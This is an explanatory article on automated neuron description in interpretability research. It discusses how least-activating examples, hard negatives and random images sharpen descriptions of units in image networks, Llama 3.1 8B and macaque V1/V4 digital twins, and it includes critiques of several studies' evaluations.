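If a neuron's most activating images show indoor dogs, a contrast set of indoor cats and outdoor dogs leaves "dog indoors" as the only description that fits. With ten images of each kind, "dog" has a recall of 100 per cent but a precision of only 50 per cent, because it also matches the outdoor dogs, while "dog indoors" has 100 per cent for both.

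The cat on the sofa and the dog on the beach are *hard negatives*, images that resemble the top images but don't activate the unit. An image picked at random is more likely to be like the empty beach. The unit's least activating images could be hard negatives, such as cats on sofas, or they could be empty snowfields, which count against none of the five descriptions.

Researchers can use such images in three ways:

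- *As a contrast.* The explainer sees them next to the top images and removes or qualifies any concept that fits both sets.
- *As a second feature.* The explainer describes them separately, for example as "snow", and the neuron gets one description for each end.
- *As test items.* The explainer never sees them, but the simulator has to predict low activations for them, so a description that is too broad gets a lower score.

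Only the second use requires images from the very bottom of the ranking. For the other two, any image that does not activate the neuron can work, and a hard negative is often better.

### Removing the concepts that both sets share

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, used contrast in a system called FALCON. It describes features in the last layer of an image network as follows:

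1. Collect the images that activate the feature above a threshold, and crop each to the part that matters most.
2. Use CLIP to find the five captions that best match each crop in LAION-400M, a collection of captions from the web.
3. For each word, find the best-matching caption that contains it for each image, and average these match scores over the images. An image whose captions lack the word counts as 0.
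4. Find captions for a set of low-activating images too, and discard every word that comes up there.

For one feature, the highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37), "dog" (0.30), "shaggy" (0.29), "coat" (0.26), "komondor" (0.20) and "corded" (0.16). "White" and "dog", the least specific of these, also came up for the low-activating images. Discarding them left a good description of the komondor, a breed of dog with a white coat that hangs in cords.

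*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating descriptions of neurons, summarises FALCON as collecting the "least activating images". But FALCON doesn't take the bottom of the ranking. It looks for images that meet two conditions:

h < ε and r·μ ≥ 0.7

Here h is the image's activation of the target feature, and ε is the average activation of that feature. The list r contains the image's activations of all the other features, and μ is the average of these lists over the top images. So FALCON selects hard negatives, which activate the target feature less than average but otherwise resemble the top images. One of the least activating images might have shown a keyboard, which would have given no reason to discard "dog".

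Discarding words is a crude form of contrast, though. In the indoor dog example, the word "dog" would also match the outdoor dogs, and "indoors" would also match the cats, so FALCON would discard both words and lose the correct description. It succeeded with the komondor because a specific word names that combination of properties. A language model that sees both sets of images could keep the combination even if each word alone is too broad.

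Kalibhat and colleagues asked people to compare FALCON's descriptions of 115 features with those from two earlier systems, MILAN and Network Dissection. People preferred FALCON's 86 per cent of the time and MILAN's 13 per cent. However, the participants saw high-activating and low-activating images side by side and had to choose the description that fitted only the high-activating ones. This favoured FALCON, which had already discarded words that fitted the low-activating images, whereas the other systems had never used those images. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of discarding those words, because the systems differ in many other ways.

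FALCON also requires a feature to activate strongly for more than ten images, and only about a fifth of the features did. Kalibhat and colleagues found that pairs of features were often easier to describe, because images that activated both had more in common. But a combination of features can lack hard negatives. In one of their examples, no image in the dataset met the two conditions for a hard negative.

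### A description for each sign

Choi and colleagues described both ends of the activation range of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons are gated, and their outputs can be strongly positive or strongly negative. For each neuron, the researchers collected the excerpts with the most positive and the most negative activations, and the explainer described each set separately.

One neuron's most positive excerpts mention the eastern Sierra and the east coast of the United States. Its most negative ones mention Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. The low end looks like an anti-feature, since both ends concern American geography but differ in direction. But Choi and colleagues chose this neuron because they found the relation between its ends interesting, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are.

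The explainer wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each set of excerpts, and the researchers kept the one with the best score. On the 100 neurons that the expert also described, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real activations, compared with 0.55 for the expert's. These comparisons used one randomly chosen sign per neuron, and the researchers give only averages over both signs. There is little reason to expect one sign to be harder to describe, because the sign of a gated neuron's output is arbitrary.

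Two descriptions may still be too few, because a gated neuron's gate g and its second sum u can each be positive or negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) distinguish all four combinations of signs in *GLUScope*, a tool for analysing such neurons, and report that these combinations sometimes have quite different functions. For example, an output of about 1.1 can come from g = 1 and u = 1.5 or from g = −1 and u = −4. A ranking by output mixes these two cases, so the examples at one end could show two unrelated features.

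Describing the two ends separately also misses a chance to contrast them. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 top excerpts of the same sign and five random ones, so they never tested a description of one end on excerpts from the other. "Places in the United States" fits both ends of the geography neuron and might have scored well for each. Testing the positive description on the most negative excerpts too would show that it is too broad.

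### Monkey neurons described at both ends

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, produced written descriptions of 438 neurons in macaque V1 and 205 in V4, using digital twins from Franke et al. They described the high end of every neuron, but the low end only for the non-sparse ones (343 in V1 and 166 in V4).

The procedure had six steps:

1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through each twin, with the same contrast inside the receptive field, and take the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted responses.
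2. Have Gemini 3.0 Pro, a multimodal model made by Google, write a detailed paragraph about each photograph, covering its colours, textures, lighting and layout.
3. Have Gemini condense the paragraphs into a short description of the feature, including its size, position and colours, and which properties can vary without affecting the response much.
4. Have Gemini turn the description into 15 prompts, and use the image generator Imagen 4.0 to make a new picture from each.
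5. Rotate, slightly shift and rescale each picture, and keep the version with the most extreme predicted response in the intended direction.
6. Check where that response ranks among the twin's responses to the 1.2 million photographs.

The researchers converted the photographs to text first because vision-language models are poor at comparing many images at once, especially when the shared property is something like orientation. To check that the text kept enough detail, they had Imagen recreate the photographs from it. The recreated pictures resembled the originals much more than unrelated photographs, as measured by a separate vision network.

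The high end of one V4 neuron was described as a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like shape. The V1 descriptions were mostly about edge orientation, stripe width and which side was lighter. Physiologists have known about these preferences for decades, so it is reassuring that the procedure recovered them without any instructions about V1.

The paper describes the third step in two ways. In one passage, Gemini looks for features that distinguish the high set from the low set, which would make the low images a contrast. But the printed prompt mentions only strongly activating images, and according to other passages, Gemini summarised each set separately. In that case, the study treated the low end as a second feature.

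The table shows the percentage of neurons for which the new pictures reached the most extreme 5 per cent and 1 per cent of responses at the intended end. For comparison, it also gives the results for random photographs rotated, shifted and rescaled in the same way.

| Area and end | Neurons | Extreme 5%: from descriptions | Extreme 5%: random | Extreme 1%: from descriptions | Extreme 1%: random |
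|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, high end | 205 | 96.1 | 8.8 | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4, low end | 166 | 97.6 | 13.3 | 78.9 | 0.0 |
| V1, high end | 438 | 96.1 | 8.1 | 80.6 | 0.7 |
| V1, low end | 343 | 56.6 | 23.5 | 47.8 | 4.0 |

In V4, descriptions of the low end worked about as well as descriptions of the high end. This adds to the evidence that the least activating images of V4 neurons share features. A short description was enough to make new images with the same effect on the twin, whereas a similarity score can be high even if nobody can say what the images have in common.

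In V1, the low-end descriptions mostly either worked well or failed completely. About 164 of the 343 neurons reached the lowest 1 per cent, only about 40 more reached the lowest 10 per cent, and the other 139 or so reached neither.

Lad and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the failures. A single description may merge the many different kinds of image that suppress a V1 neuron, or language and image generators may be too imprecise about details such as orientation and stripe width. The first explanation seems better, because the second should also have affected the high end in V1, where 96.1 per cent of the descriptions worked. Lad and colleagues also point out that an imprecise picture is more likely to fall within a broad range of suppressing images than within a narrow range of preferred ones. Imprecision would therefore make the low end easier. Clustering the least activating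 images before describing them could show whether separate descriptions work better.

### How much the monkey results show

The comparison with random photographs may be less fair than it looks. According to the caption of the results table, the percentages are based on the best generated picture for each neuron. If each neuron had 15 pictures to choose from, the random condition should also use the best of 15. Even without rotation, at least one of 15 random photographs would reach the top 5 per cent for about 54 per cent of neurons:

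1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

The reported figures for random photographs are far lower, so they can't be based on the best of 15. Elsewhere, the paper reports the median response to each neuron's generated pictures. If the table also uses medians, the comparison is fair and the results are more impressive than the caption suggests. If it uses the best picture, the 56.6 per cent for the low end in V1 is hardly better than chance. The results for the extreme 1 per cent are safer, because the best of 15 random photographs would reach that range for only about 14 per cent of neurons before any rotation. The V4 results are far above that level at both ends.

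All the tests used the twins, and the monkeys never saw the generated pictures. Lad and colleagues also warn that the models have a lot in common. The photographs come from ImageNet, the V4 twins use a network trained on ImageNet, and the training data of Gemini and Imagen probably overlap with it. Features common in such photographs may be easy for Gemini to describe, Imagen to draw and the twins to recognise. This can't explain the whole difference from random photographs, because those went through the same twins, but the descriptions may work less well for other kinds of image.

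The test is also easier than predicting responses to arbitrary images. Suppose a neuron responds to all glossy round objects, but the description mentions only eyes. Pictures of eyes would still produce extreme responses, so the description would pass despite omitting marbles and buttons. If only the best picture counts, a description that is too broad could also pass.

The study therefore shows that a short description can capture a feature of the low end of many V4 neurons. Lad and colleagues never compared the high-end description alone with both descriptions together, so the study doesn't show whether adding the low-end description improves predictions. They found a correlation of 0.36 in V4 between the similarity of neurons' descriptions and the similarity of their responses, but this analysis used only the most activating images. To measure the value of the low-end description, they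 could give a language model one or both descriptions and ask which of two ordinary photographs activates the twin more. Gondur and colleagues found that people did best at a similar task with images from both ends, but written descriptions may preserve less of that benefit.

### Describing the whole range

Descriptions of the two ends still leave out most of the images a neuron responds to. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much this matters in ResNet50 by setting one feature map's activations to zero at a time and recording how the network's accuracy and loss changed for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then ranked the images by the map's average activation and calculated how much of the total change, counting both improvements and declines, came from the highest-ranked images.

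| Images, from the most activating down | First layer | Last stage | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10 per cent | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50 per cent | 55% | 85% | 77% |

MILAN bases its description of a unit on the unit's top 15 images. On average, each of these images contributes nearly nine times as much to the unit's effect as a typical image, but together they account for only about a quarter of one per cent of it. In the first layer, the effect is spread almost evenly over the whole ranking.

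These figures support looking at the middle of the range more than at the bottom. In the last stage, a ReLU has already set the activations of strongly inhibiting images to zero, so setting them to zero again changes nothing.

Instead of a single label, Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁P(c₁|x) + w₂P(c₂|x) + …

where P(c|x) is the probability that image x contains concept c. They fit the weights to images from the whole range and use up to ten concepts per unit. The description of unit 136 in the last stage starts with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Further down the range, the unit also responds to dogs and similar animals. A row of top images would show only the snow, and a row of bottom images would probably not show the dogs either, because dogs activate the unit moderately.

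A weighted sum could also include inhibition. A weight of −2 for "cat" would mean that cats lower the activation, so the unit wouldn't need a separate description of its low end. But Oikarinen and Weng's search considers the concepts with the highest weights first, which seems to favour those that raise the activation. The zeros that the ReLU produces also hide how strongly other concepts inhibit the unit.

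On 10,000 images not used for fitting, the predictions for units in the last stage of ResNet50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations. The best earlier method scored 0.19 and MILAN scored 0.09. Some of this advantage comes from allowing several concepts with fitted weights, while the earlier methods give only one description. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14 per cent of the variance in the activations.

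In a second, harder test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0 means the predictions were no better than always using the unit's average activation. Their descriptions scored 0.073, and no earlier method scored above 0.022. So the weighted sums are better than single labels, but they are still far from able to replace the units.

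Another way to cover the range is to divide it into parts and describe each one. Oikarinen and Weng mention a method that splits the range into five parts but produces about 15 concepts per unit, which they consider hard to understand. For language models, *NeuronScope* (2026) divides a description by meaning instead. One model writes broad descriptions from strongly activating excerpts, others split these into separate meanings, and a final model makes each meaning more precise using the neuron's activations as feedback. Top examples can't show that a description is too broad, so this last step must use examples that fit the description but might not activate the neuron.

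### Random, hard or least activating images

The main objection to using least activating images is that random images or hard negatives may be more useful. The indoor dog example and the komondor results support this objection. None of the studies described here compares the three kinds of image on the same neurons, so the question has to be settled indirectly for now.

Random examples are easy to obtain, but it can take many of them to reveal a mistake. Choi and colleagues added five random excerpts to each test to penalise broad descriptions. Suppose a neuron responds to dogs only when they are indoors, and 6 per cent of the images in a dataset show dogs outdoors. The chance that five random images include none of these is 0.94⁵, or about 73 per cent, so in most tests "dog" would score as well as "dog indoors". With 50 random images, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But if only one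 image in a thousand exposes the mistake, 50 random images will include no such image 95 per cent of the time, whereas a single well-chosen hard negative can reveal the mistake.

A test made up only of hard negatives would exaggerate how often a description fails. The description "dog" correctly predicts that a neuron won't activate on beaches, keyboards or bowls of soup, and unrelated images like these make up most of a dataset. Including random images shows how often the mistakes revealed by hard negatives matter in practice. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simpler test in which a model reads a description and decides which of several excerpts activate the feature. The difficulty of this test depends heavily on where the non-activating excerpts come from. If they are all about unrelated subjects, even a vague description will do well.

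Hard negatives can also be generated rather than taken from a ranking. OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples to its descriptions and then revise the descriptions using the neuron's activations on them, and the scores improved. For a vision network, an image generator could make the counterexamples. If the current description is "dog", it could draw dogs on beaches, in snow and in kitchens, and running these images through the network would show which of them activate the unit. This would also help when the dataset contains no suitable images, as happened with FALCON.

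Precision on close cases also matters for practical uses of the descriptions. Choi and colleagues built a tool that lets people change a language model's behaviour by adjusting groups of neurons. In early trials, they found that this works better when a description also specifies related contexts where the neuron is not relevant. These contexts are much more like hard negatives than like the lowest-activating examples.

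Sometimes the least activating examples are hard negatives. The most and least activating images for the curve detector in InceptionV1 both show curves, so the least activating ones are evidence against the description "curve" and suggest that orientation matters. The negative excerpts of the geography neuron are likewise evidence against "places in the United States". We should expect hard negatives from an anti-feature, because it differs from the preferred feature in only one property. If the low-end feature is unrelated to the high-end one, the least activating images may be no better than random ones for narrowing a description.

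An unrelated low-end feature can still explain why a hard negative fails to activate a neuron. For example, a unit might respond to dogs in kitchens but not to dogs in snow. It might require furniture, in which case the description should be "dog indoors", or snow might inhibit it, in which case the description should be "dog, but not in snow". If the unit's least activating images are full of snow, inhibition is more likely. A picture of a dog on a plain grey background can test this, because it should activate the unit if snow inhibits it, but not if the unit requires furniture.
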